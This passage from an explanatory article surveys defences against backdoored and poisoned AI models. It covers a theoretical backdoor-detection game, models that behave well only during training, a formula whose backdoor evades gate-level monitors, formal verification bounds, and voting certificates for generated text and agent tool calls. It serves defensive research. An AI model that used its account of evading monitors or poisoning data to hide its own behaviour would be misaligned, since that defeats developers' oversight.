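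Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program by accident. Christiano and colleagues are also interested in models that learn by themselves to behave well only during training, but they say their game fits this case imperfectly, because nobody draws a random trigger and a defender who relearns the model may relearn the bad behaviour too. They hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, like the depth check for trees. One of their examples, a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, shows how difficult this could be. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checks the gates for unusual signals would find none.

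### Formal guarantees for language models

Formal verification tries to prove that a model meets a stated condition on every input in a given set. This is easy for the small sign classifier. If every stop sign has an ordinary score of at most −4 and the yellow square adds v·t, with t between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is −4 + v. With v = 3, that score is −1, which proves that the square can't make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit. With v = 9, the highest possible score is +5, which reveals the backdoor.

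For a deep network, a verifier can carry such bounds from layer to layer, but they become loose. Suppose a number a lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(a). The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term, 0 to 1, computes a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. After many layers, such errors can leave a bound that rules nothing out. Checking every prompt individually would take even longer than trying every possible trigger. The verifier also needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour, and nobody has one for harmful advice or subtly insecure code.

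*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) avoids these bounds by extending the voting certificate to generated text. Separate copies of a language model train on separate parts of the data and vote on each token. The method can guarantee stability, meaning that the attacker can't change the text at all, or validity, meaning that the attacker can't bring about a particular harmful output.

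The two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 copies are choosing the next word of a command, with 400 votes for "transfer", 350 for "send", 250 for "pay" and none for "delete". An attacker can tie "send" with "transfer" by moving 25 votes. Tying "delete" for the lead requires moving 250, because the attacker must take votes from both "transfer" and "send" until all four words have 250. Many changes of wording are harmless, so validity is often the guarantee that matters. Stability suits details such as the quantities in a laboratory procedure.

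When a model generates text, unlike when it classifies an input, an attacker who changes one token also changes the text that the copies see when they vote on later tokens, so the certificates for those tokens no longer apply. A sequence is therefore only as stable as its least stable token. To force a particular phrase, an attacker must win the vote at every token in it, which is at least as hard as winning the vote at the hardest one.

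Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, would stay valid even if an attacker modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In preference learning, they certified stability for stretches of eight tokens. In one setting, with nine poisoned examples allowed, they certified validity over 20 tokens or more in more than 90% of cases. Voting also cut the success rates of real backdoor attacks from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. Ordinary instruction tuning was considerably more secure than direct preference optimisation, as measured by their certificates.

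These are the first certificates of their kind for generated text. Running the models takes a lot of computation, since every copy has to process every token. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the vote much faster but weakens the guarantee. The certificates cover only the data that the developer divided among the copies. If all the copies start from one pretrained model, they all inherit any backdoor in it.

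If the pretraining data were also divided, withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take a unanimous vote of more than 500 models. Splitting the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues among that many models would give each about 520 million tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest set in their experiment.
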